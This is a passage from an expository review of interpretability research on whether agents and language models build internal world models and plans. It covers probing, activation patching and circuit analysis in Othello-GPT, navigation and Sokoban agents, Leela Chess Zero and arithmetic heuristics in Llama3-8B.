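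### Whether good play produced a worse board

The championship network's higher probe error is limited evidence that training for good play weakens a world model. Like the taxi networks, the championship network learned by imitation rather than from reward. Li and colleagues also trained it on only about 112,000 games (80% of 140,526), whereas the random-game network had 20 million, nearly 180 times as many.

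Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on different amounts of the same two datasets. With 20,000 games each, all seven made fewer illegal moves after training on championship games than after training on random games, with error rates of 4.8% to 17.7% compared with 23.7% to 37.8%. Versions that had first trained on ordinary text also did better with championship games. The models trained on random games still made errors on 7.7% to 16.3% of moves after 2 million games, but on fewer than 0.1% after the full set.

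This doesn't show that expert games teach the board better. Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of game it had trained on, and expert games may be easier to continue legally because they repeat popular openings. Predicting legal moves is also only indirect evidence that a model represents the board accurately. But the results make the amount of data a very plausible explanation for the championship network's weaker record. Researchers could test this by training a network on 112,000 random games and probing it for the board.

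The championship network may have used more of its record than the random-game network did. Li and colleagues altered one tile at a time in each network's record and measured how much this reduced the probability of the network's chosen move. In the random-game network, the tiles that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other tiles mattered too, as we would expect if it predicts strategic moves.

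Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a representation of the board, but without using probes, which they note can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They fitted a single linear mapping between the activations of two models and checked whether matching features lined up. They report up to 99% accuracy, even without examples of which features corresponded, and conclude that the models had learned similar versions of the board's layout. This supports the original finding, but the layout, meaning which tiles are next to which, never changes, so a model could represent it perfectly and still fail to track the discs.

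### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Agents trained on reward can also build a record of something they never observe. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision or touch to reach a given point in simulations of real houses. The agents sensed only their position and heading relative to where they started, and they earned reward for moving closer to the goal and for reaching it. Their network had a general-purpose memory and no component designed to hold a map.

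The agents succeeded in 95.1% of attempts in new houses. They mostly followed walls, but a simple wall-following heuristic doesn't seem to explain how efficient their paths were. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, compared with 46% for a program that heads for the goal and follows any wall in its way, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

The researchers trained a decoder, a larger kind of probe, to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory at the end of a trip. They tested it on houses that were new to both the agent and the decoder, and scored each drawing by dividing the area marked in both the drawn and true plans by the area marked in either. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network that the researchers moved along the same paths. The decoder relied partly on what houses are usually like, for instance by drawing a second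 wall parallel to one the agent had followed. It could make the same guesses when reading the untrained network, so the difference in scores must come from what the trained agents had stored.

A simpler, linear probe predicted with 98% accuracy whether the agent had just hit something, although the agent had no collision sensor. A probe using only 10 of the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory was still 96% accurate.

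Wijmans and colleagues then gave one agent's final memory to a second agent and had it make the same trip. The second agent reached an efficiency of 85.0%, 13 points above agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network. It cut out the first agent's detours and crossed spaces the first agent had never entered. The memory was just as useful for the return trip, so it held more than a list of moves. Because the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, the transplant shows that the information is usable, but not that the first agent used all of it. Limiting how far back an agent's memory went gave better evidence that agents use what they remember. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, and agents with no memory almost always failed.

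The goal also shaped what the agents remembered. The researchers could decode an agent's past positions less accurately for detours that had turned out to be useless. An agent trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, learned the shortest routes there but failed every attempt in new houses. Reward can therefore produce a fairly detailed map when the agent has to navigate many unfamiliar houses and has no easier way to find out where the walls are.

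Results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%) but lower on another measure (53.1% against 61.8%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that vision offers easier solutions, so the agent has less need for a detailed map. If so, an agent with better senses could form a poorer internal model, because it can look at the walls when it needs to.

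### A map inside a language-model agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through mazes ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The agent received the whole maze as text at every step, so it didn't need to explore the maze or remember it. The researchers recorded activations at a few markers after this text, just before and just after the model reasoned about its move. The probe took these activations and a cell's coordinates as input and predicted what was in the cell.

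A non-linear probe labelled up to 75.7% of cells correctly. It nearly always identified the goal's cell, but it often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. It located walls less reliably. Its best predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two cells off.

A linear probe classified only 39.1% of cells correctly, from which Arghal and colleagues infer that the network encodes the maze non-linearly. But this probe would have done poorly even if the encoding were linear, because it could only add a contribution from a cell's coordinates to a contribution from the activations, and predicting what the cell contains requires comparing the two. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each Othello tile.

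The researchers also worked out the best moves on each decoded map. The agent's actions were optimal on that map 82.5% of the time, and 57.9% of its mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The agent's actions were optimal in the real maze more often, about 87% of the time, which would be odd if the decoded map guided them. Some mistakes would also be optimal on a wrong map by chance, since there are only four moves and often two of them lead towards the goal. The agent's actions matched the decoded map better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives any action more chances to count as optimal.

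After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model seems to replace information about the maze with information about its decision. Probing only the later activations would therefore underestimate what the agent had represented about the maze before reasoning.

### Models trained to predict the screen

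Some agents learn a separate model that predicts what they will see next. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two of these models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

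In Breakout, linear probes for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. For its vertical position, the R² was only 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, the R² for the ball was at least 0.95 in both models. A linear probe on Breakout's raw pixels could not read the ball's position at all, so the models had made it much easier to read. The same probe could read the paddle and the score almost perfectly from raw pixels, so we learn little from probing the models for them.

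These results are mainly about detecting the ball's current position rather than predicting its path. In IRIS, a probe on the component that compresses a single frame already reached an R² of 0.83, and the transformer that predicts what happens next added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles motion, which a probe for the current position would miss.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations in the direction the probe found for each variable, and stronger pushes changed the predictions more. This is weaker evidence than the Othello intervention, because a stronger push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, and measured how much the predictions changed but not whether the ball moved to the expected place. The study also didn't include an agent trained only on reward, so it doesn't show how much prediction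 training contributed to how clearly the activations encode the ball.

### Probing for what reward does not require

Most of these probes looked for information that is useful for the task, such as the location of the walls for a blind agent or of the ball for a Breakout player. To test whether training on reward leaves gaps in an agent's model, researchers should probe for a variable that never affects reward, such as the lamp under the corridor's original goal. The network shouldn't be able to copy this variable directly from its current input. Researchers should also compare the agent with an untrained network and with a network of the same design trained to predict observations.

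Suppose the probe can read information about the lamp from the prediction-trained network but does no better on the reward-trained agent than on the untrained network. The result on the prediction-trained network shows that the design can hold the information, that experience reveals it, and that the probe can find it. The reward-trained agent therefore most likely did not learn it. If the probe fails on all three networks, the problem may be the probe or the data.

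*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) came close to this design. Its agents explored a simulated room with objects of 50 shapes and 10 colours, and earned a reward of 1 for each object they visited, whatever its shape or colour. Some agents also trained on a prediction objective, which was either to tell real future observations from unrelated ones (contrastive) or to generate the future images (pixel).

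At the end of each episode, a decoder received the agent's internal state and a question such as "What shape is the red object?". The decoder's training didn't affect the agent. For comparison, one agent received blank images, so its decoder could rely only on the question, and another had trained on the questions directly.

| Agent | Shape | Colour | Colour of an object near another | Number of objects of a given colour |
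|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank images | 4% | 10% | 9% | 24% |
| Reward only | 4% | 10% | 9% | 38% |
| Reward and contrastive prediction | 6% | 8% | 10% | 39% |
| Reward and pixel prediction | 72% | 81% | 59% | 57% |
| Reward and the questions themselves | 96% | 81% | 72% | 57% |

The reward-only agent visited every object more than once, but the decoder predicted the objects' shapes and colours from its activations no better than chance. More powerful decoders improved the results for the pixel-prediction agent but not for the reward-only agent. The experiment had no untrained network for comparison, but this matters little for the main result. The agents shared a basic design and the reward-only agent scored at chance, so the design alone can't explain the pixel-prediction agent's success.

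This is good evidence that an agent trained only on reward can lack information about properties that don't affect the reward, but it concerns what the agent remembers. Das and colleagues asked their questions at the end of the episode, when the object was often out of sight, so the reward-only agent might have encoded an object's colour while looking at it and lost it afterwards.

Contrastive prediction did no better than reward, so adding a prediction objective is not always enough. A result from Anand and colleagues' Atari networks may explain why. In a boxing game with a clock on the screen, a network trained by a contrastive method encoded the clock well (an F1 of 0.79) but barely encoded the boxers' positions (0.04 to 0.19). The network could identify the right frame from the clock alone, so training did little to make it encode anything else. Evidently, prediction can also produce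 shallow representations when it has an easy solution. Generating whole images has a different weakness, because a small object such as a ball covers few pixels and getting it wrong adds little to the error. For small objects, pixel prediction scored 0.31, while an untrained network scored 0.19 and the researchers' own method, which compares small patches of consecutive frames, scored 0.51.

Across all 22 games, the average was 0.58 for pixel prediction and between 0.61 and 0.68 for contrastive methods. These comparisons used an agent trained on reward only to collect some of the data. Probing that agent's network for the same variables, sorted by whether they affect the game score, would test many more kinds of information than shape and colour.

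### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe finds. The unused-rules agent is an extreme case, and GPT-OSS-20B may be a real one. Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with activations from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. At the markers where their probes had worked, replacing the activations in a single layer didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either in the text of the maze or just before the answer. The information at the markers may be a by-product that the model never uses, or the model may hold other copies that make up for the change.

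A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. The researchers may have looked for it in the wrong terms, as with black and white discs in Othello, or in the wrong layer. In Breakout, linear probes for the ball scored as low as −1.45 in DIAMOND's early layers and 0.81 at its narrowest point. The type of probe matters too. In one later layer, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a non-linear one 0.91. A probe can also fail because it had too few training examples. Failure is informative when the same probe succeeds on a comparable network, as it did for Das and colleagues.

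Probes also can't detect rules that always hold in an environment. A probe learns from examples with different labels, such as "lamp on" and "lamp off". In the corridor, toggling always switches the lamp, so every example of the rule would have the same label, and the probe would have no difference to learn from. The rule could be built into the agent's weights and affect every prediction without appearing as a variable in its activations.

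To get around this, researchers could vary the rule. They might train an agent in corridors where the switch works in some episodes and is broken in others, let it find out which by trying the switch, and then probe for whether the switch works. They could also probe for the result of an action the agent has not taken, such as the lamp's condition if the agent toggled the switch now. If a simple probe succeeded, that would suggest the agent had already computed the result. A more complex probe might succeed by reading only the lamp's present condition and applying the rule itself.

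## Changing an agent's internal states to see what it uses

To find out whether an agent uses the information a probe has found, researchers change the activations that seem to carry it and watch how the agent behaves. Suppose the corridor agent has the goal "enter cell 4 with the lamp off" and can see the lamp only at the start of the episode. The lamp is off, and the agent is in cell 2. The researchers edit its activations until the probe reads "on". If the agent uses this record of the lamp's state, it should toggle the switch, even though that will turn the lamp on. If it still goes right, as it would have without the edit, either it doesn't use the record or it has another copy that the edit missed.

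The prediction has to be this specific because almost any large edit to a network changes what it does. Researchers also try a random edit of the same size and an edit with the wrong target, such as the agent's record of its position. The lamp edit is good evidence only if these other edits don't make the agent toggle too.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers can also take the new activations from another run of the same network, a method called activation patching. They run the network on a "clean" input and on a slightly different "corrupted" one. Then they repeat the clean run, replace one component's activations with those from the corrupted run, and let the rest of the network run as normal. If the output changes a lot, the component carried information that differs between the two inputs and affects the output. The choice of corrupted input determines what researchers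 can learn from the test. If the two inputs differ in both the lamp and the agent's position, researchers can't tell from a patch which of them mattered.

An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test a complete hypothesis about what the network computes. Researchers write down an algorithm, such as "toggle if the lamp is on, otherwise go right", and specify which activations hold each of its variables. They then take two runs of the network and copy the activations that supposedly hold the lamp's state from the second run into the first. They work out what the algorithm would do given the lamp's state from the second run and everything else from the first. The hypothesis passes the test if the network makes the same choice as the algorithm across many such pairs of runs.

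### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

Editing Othello-GPT's internal record of the board changed its predictions, but that network had learned from recorded games. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by reward to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. It can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

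The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and co-authors introduced in 2019. It has no separate model of the game and isn't trained to predict the next state. Each of its three layers has 32 activations for every square of the board. The network keeps these activations from one move to the next and updates them three times before each move, in steps called ticks. Each update mainly combines a square's activations with those of its neighbours, using the same weights for every square.

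Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes could answer "never" if the agent would not do so in the rest of the episode. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square, so it had little chance of working out a route by itself. These probes did far better than similar ones that received the visible board instead.

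When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often with several growing at once. In one level, the agent first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the arrows became steadily better predictions of its later actions.

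To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues tried to make it follow a worse one. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then edited the activations of individual squares by adding a linear probe's weights for one answer, which pushes the probe towards that answer. The edits added the "never" weights to squares along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

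| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets of random weights. Evidently, just disturbing the activations along the short route was sometimes enough to divert the agent. The box edits in the third layer are the most convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

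### Thinking time and harder levels

An agent that plans should benefit from more time to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and found that six extra thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. Without the extra steps, the agent tended to push the first box onto a target too early, which sometimes made the level impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues saved their agent at many points early in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its plans could be decoded well with the probes.

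The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduced its reward. While it circled, its plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar points in other episodes. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, so most of them probably gave it time to finish its plan before pushing a box.

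The two teams worked at the same time but share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so their studies aren't fully independent. Taufeeque and colleagues did, however, test their edits on standard hard levels rather than specially built ones. Edits to the planned direction of a box changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them. Some failures were sensible, because the edits would have made the agent push a box somewhere it could never leave. Edits to the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with all three alternatives, although the probe for that direction was fairly accurate.

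*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, explains part of this gap by looking directly at the network's activations. Every square has 32 activations in each of the three layers, one per channel, which makes 96 channels in total. The paper identifies 59 that hold planned paths, including one that is high on squares where the agent plans to push a box to the right. Editing the channels for the agent's own path worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so they were better at predicting the agent's behaviour than at controlling it.

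The researchers also erased what some channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The network extends its plan through the weights between these channels. If a square's "push right" channel is active, the weights activate the same channel one square to the right, which is where the box would be after the push. Other weights make the plan turn a corner or extend it backwards from a target. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When the plan contains two paths for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the weights as part of a learned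 transition model, since they encode how each move changes a position and which moves are impossible. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

### How far the Sokoban agent's knowledge extends

The DRC agent is strong evidence that training on reward alone can produce an agent that predicts future states and uses those predictions to choose its actions. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent would learn anything its goal doesn't require, because every rule of Sokoban affects whether the agent can finish a level.

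Larger levels keep the same rules but test whether the agent's knowledge carries over to new situations. The DRC's output stage accepts only boards of the size used in training, 10 × 10 including the outer walls. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from the last layer. Without retraining, the modified agent solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than the training size, but only 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension and 64 of 484 that were larger in both. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes seen in training. In a series of simple zig-zag corridors, it solved every level up to 15 × 15 and none from 16 × 16 upwards, however much thinking time it had.

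The agent may fail on long routes because it can't maintain a long plan, rather than because it lacks a rule for moving boxes. When the researchers later multiplied the plan-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. This is only one level, but it shows how an edit can help to distinguish a poor planner from an agent that lacks a rule, which is often difficult from behaviour alone.

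The agent's preference for short routes is also less general than it looks. Its path channels contain no comparison of plan lengths, even though every step reduces its reward. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path's two ends meet first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make it choose the longer of two routes. In their 2024 study, they had also looked for signs that the agent estimates the value of several complete plans and picks the best. They found none, but they have low confidence in this negative result.

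Bush and colleagues also report planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary network. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. The DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban because a push affects only nearby squares and the network's activations have the same layout as the board.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

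The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, and it plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square's activations at a time.

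The experiment used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations for h4, where the rook lands on the third move, should affect its choice of the first move.

To make a corrupted version of each puzzle, the researchers looked for a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such a change should have little effect on simple heuristics that both networks share. The researchers measured how each patch changed the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to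 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the first move, the third move or the corruption, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, in this case between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking that single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple probe identified the best third move with 92% accuracy.

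These results show that Leela uses look-ahead in some positions. The puzzles came from a filter designed to find such positions, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, usually to capture a piece that Leela has sacrificed, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The Sokoban agent is a clearer example of what reward alone can produce, because Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learned partly by imitating a search that applies the rules of chess.

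Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Other heads mattered more when all three moves landed on one square, and no single head had a strong effect in two other types of puzzle. Leela also behaved differently when checkmate was near. Cruz found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but a probe for that move was not very accurate. In puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing Leela's internal states for the squares of one often made it choose the other, so it seems to consider more than one line of play.

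An agent can also look ahead correctly and still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner and colleagues' tests to "forgotten" puzzles, where Leela does not end up choosing the solution, to determine whether look-ahead fails on these puzzles or works normally but is overridden by something else in the network. The paper's subtitle gives its conclusion, that "learned priors override look-ahead". These priors are preferences among moves that the network acquired in training. An agent can therefore use its knowledge in some situations but not in others.

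### The charge of circularity

Richens and colleagues, whose theorem shows how to recover a world model from an agent's choices alone, object to using interventions as proof that an agent has such a model. In these interventions, researchers edit the agent's internal record of the world and expect it to behave as if the world had really changed. They argue that this assumes the agent acts competently when something interferes with its environment. But Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with enough such changes must have a causal model, so the test may assume what it is supposed to establish.

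The objection isn't decisive, because researchers check whether the agent responds correctly instead of assuming that it will, and sometimes it doesn't. Edits to the Sokoban agent's own direction mostly failed, and patching a single layer of GPT-OSS-20B did not change its moves. The objection is stronger against conclusions drawn from failed edits. An agent that knows the lamp's condition but plans badly might not toggle after the edit, and researchers who expected a competent response would wrongly conclude that it had no such knowledge. A few successful edits also show much less than the theorem requires, because they cover only a small part of the possible changes.

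Unlike the extraction method, interventions also provide evidence about what happens inside an agent when it chooses. For example, the edits to the Sokoban agent's plans show that particular activations affect its route.

### Maps that do the work themselves

An interchange intervention needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Denis Sutter and co-authors showed in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible map can fit almost any algorithm to a network. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, and at least one pattern leads to each possible output, the map could identify the input from its pattern and assign the values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, it could select a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The network would pass the test perfectly, even though the map had performed all of the algorithm's computation.

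This is the same problem as a powerful probe that computes the lamp's condition for itself, and the main remedy is also to restrict the map. Bush and colleagues' edits add a fixed set of 32 numbers for each direction, and the same numbers have to work on any square of any level. The path channels need no fitted map, because researchers read each one directly. Jenner and colleagues patched whole squares without fitting anything to the results. Sutter and co-authors' finding therefore does little to weaken these cases. But a simple map can miss information that a network stores in a complicated form, as the linear probes for black and white discs did in Othello, so researchers need an independent reason to believe that their map is neither too complex nor too simple.

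### Patches that create the effect they find

Simple maps can mislead researchers too. Suppose the corridor agent has two relevant activations. The first is 1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, but nothing later in the network depends on this activation. The second is always 0 in normal operation, but the agent would toggle if it ever became positive. In a run with the lamp off, the activations are (−1, 0). Researchers patch in information from a run with the lamp on, where the activations are (1, 0).

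If the researchers replace the first activation, the agent still goes right, which correctly shows that it doesn't use the record. But suppose they patch only along a direction found by a fitting method, and that direction mixes the two activations equally. The difference between the runs is (2, 0), and its component along the mixed direction is (1, 1). The patch therefore changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the agent toggles. The patch has switched on a pathway that is never active when the agent runs normally, so the researchers could wrongly conclude that the agent uses its record of the lamp. Replacing both activations completely would expose the mistake, because the agent would then go right.

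Patching can also miss information that a network uses. Cruz's probes found the opponent's future moves in Leela's activations, but patching the squares where those moves land had no significant direct effect. The network may not use this information, or it may use it by a route that the patches didn't capture. The strength of an edit also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues found that weak edits often had no effect on their Sokoban agent, while very strong ones could make it act at random.

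### Edits that have to last

A stricter test is to edit the agent's internal state once and check whether the right consequences follow over many steps without further edits. An edit that only forces the next output is unlikely to pass, because the network has to compute the later consequences itself.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran such a test on a network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. They edited its 192-number internal state once, to change one object's velocity in one direction, and then let the network predict 12 more steps without new observations. A correct edit had to change the later motion, including any collisions, as a simulator predicted. Four numbers were enough to specify a suitable edit, and a simple formula calculated them from the current situation and the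 desired change.

Liu and Chen chose the method on earlier networks, then tested it unchanged on three newly trained ones. Two passed in situations both with and without collisions, and the third passed only in those with collisions. Random edits of the same size failed on all three, and edits aimed at the wrong object or the wrong time didn't produce the intended result either. When the researchers tried to edit an object's position instead of its velocity, the edits failed the comparisons with random and wrong-object edits, so any improvement in the predictions was not evidence of a specific effect.

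In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to three models that predict images: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. They tested each on a survival game, a pole-balancing task and CoinRun. After a model had made several predictions on its own, they replaced some of its activations with the ones the real image would have produced, then let it run for eight more steps without further changes. In one CoinRun example, the patch raised STORM's accuracy at predicting the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in an unedited run.

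These patches improved the later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, although in five of them the benefit shrank over time. The researchers also tried ten methods that had to work out the edit without seeing the real image, several of them based on probes. The patch beat the best of these in eight of the nine combinations. Of the 90 pairings of a method with a model and task, 68 did worse on new test cases than on the cases used to tune them, and 25 went from helping to doing harm. An edit that works on the examples used to develop it can therefore be a poor guide to how the model represents the same quantity in general.

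Lasting effects make the objection about flexible maps less worrying, because a map that imposes an answer at one moment can't correct the network later. But a flexible enough map could in principle be trained to produce edits for their later effects. Yao and colleagues trained one kind of edit on its consequences over the next four steps, which made its effects last better in some cases. All of these networks were also trained to predict what happens next, and Liu and Chen's training included trajectories with the same kind of velocity change, so their success doesn't show that an agent trained only on reward would respond in the same way.

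Testing a reward-trained agent like this is harder because it normally sees the real environment at every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped pushing their Sokoban agent towards a bad plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that. The agent could see from the board that the plan was bad, so its recovery doesn't show that it had ignored the edit. A fairer test would edit something the agent has to remember. In a long corridor where the lamp is visible only at the start, researchers could change the agent's record of the lamp once, far from the only switch, and see whether the agent still stops at the switch many steps later.

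## Telling general rules from collections of local heuristics

The lookup agent in the corridor would do well in most intervention tests. If researchers changed its record of the lamp from "off" to "on", it would consult its entries for "lamp on" and toggle the switch, just as an agent with three general rules would. Both agents have correct knowledge and use it, but they organise it differently, which matters once the corridor gets longer or one of the corridor's rules changes. Researchers can detect this difference by working out how a network computes its answers, or by teaching it something new and seeing how it generalises.

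The first approach is circuit analysis. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the field moved from asking whether a network encodes a property, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to what algorithm connects the input to the behaviour. Only the last question is about how the computation is organised, and answering it still takes a lot of manual work.

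### How a language model subtracts

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues analysed how language models complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). Their main model, Llama3-8B, reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They replaced one component's activations at a time with those from a different problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where later layers computed the answer.

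To check that they had found the right components, the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages over many sums. This removed the outside components' information about the sum in question. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer. "Nothing" means every component has its average activations. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, so it accounted for nearly all of the model's success on these sums.

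Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output, with a strength set by its activation. One neuron responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one of the inputs, such as whether the first number was even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such heuristic.

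A simplified example shows how such heuristics can add up to a correct answer. Suppose a model is given 226 − 68. One neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers ending in 8, and a third boosts answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two heuristics, and of these only 158 fits the third. The correct answer, 158, therefore gets the largest combined boost, even though no neuron has done the subtraction.

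The researchers tested this account by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic reduced accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other sums. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because several types of heuristic support each answer. Switching off neurons whose heuristics matched a particular sum also reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number whose heuristics didn't. The heuristic assigned to each neuron therefore predicted whether the model needed that neuron for a sum, which is better evidence than a recognisable pattern of activation.

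Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The mistakes seem to come from heuristics that apply unreliably or too weakly, rather than from missing heuristics.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training. Heuristics already explained most of the arithmetic in the earliest copy that was any good at it, and they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a more general method. But these models process each number whole, while the methods children learn work digit by digit. A model that processes single digits might learn a more general procedure.

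### The rules inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, which learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier ones, keeps an internal record of the board and uses it to make these predictions. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) investigated how the network computes the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board.

Lin and colleagues found a rule in the early layers that is roughly "if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent." This is correct when the move has captured the discs in that row. But A4 might have been legal because it captured discs along a diagonal, and the discs in the row could still belong to the other player. The rule then shifts the network's record of those squares toward the wrong player, and later layers have to correct it. In many games, they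 saw the record of individual squares change back and forth from one layer to the next, as we would expect if the network were combining rules that are usually right.

Predicting legal moves also seems to rely on many separate detectors. On the board, 1,036 line patterns can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns making the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. In three of the network's later layers, these neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 raised coverage in those layers to 90.6%.

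Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which is a useful heuristic because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves. Lin and colleagues presented their work as an interim report and said they could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

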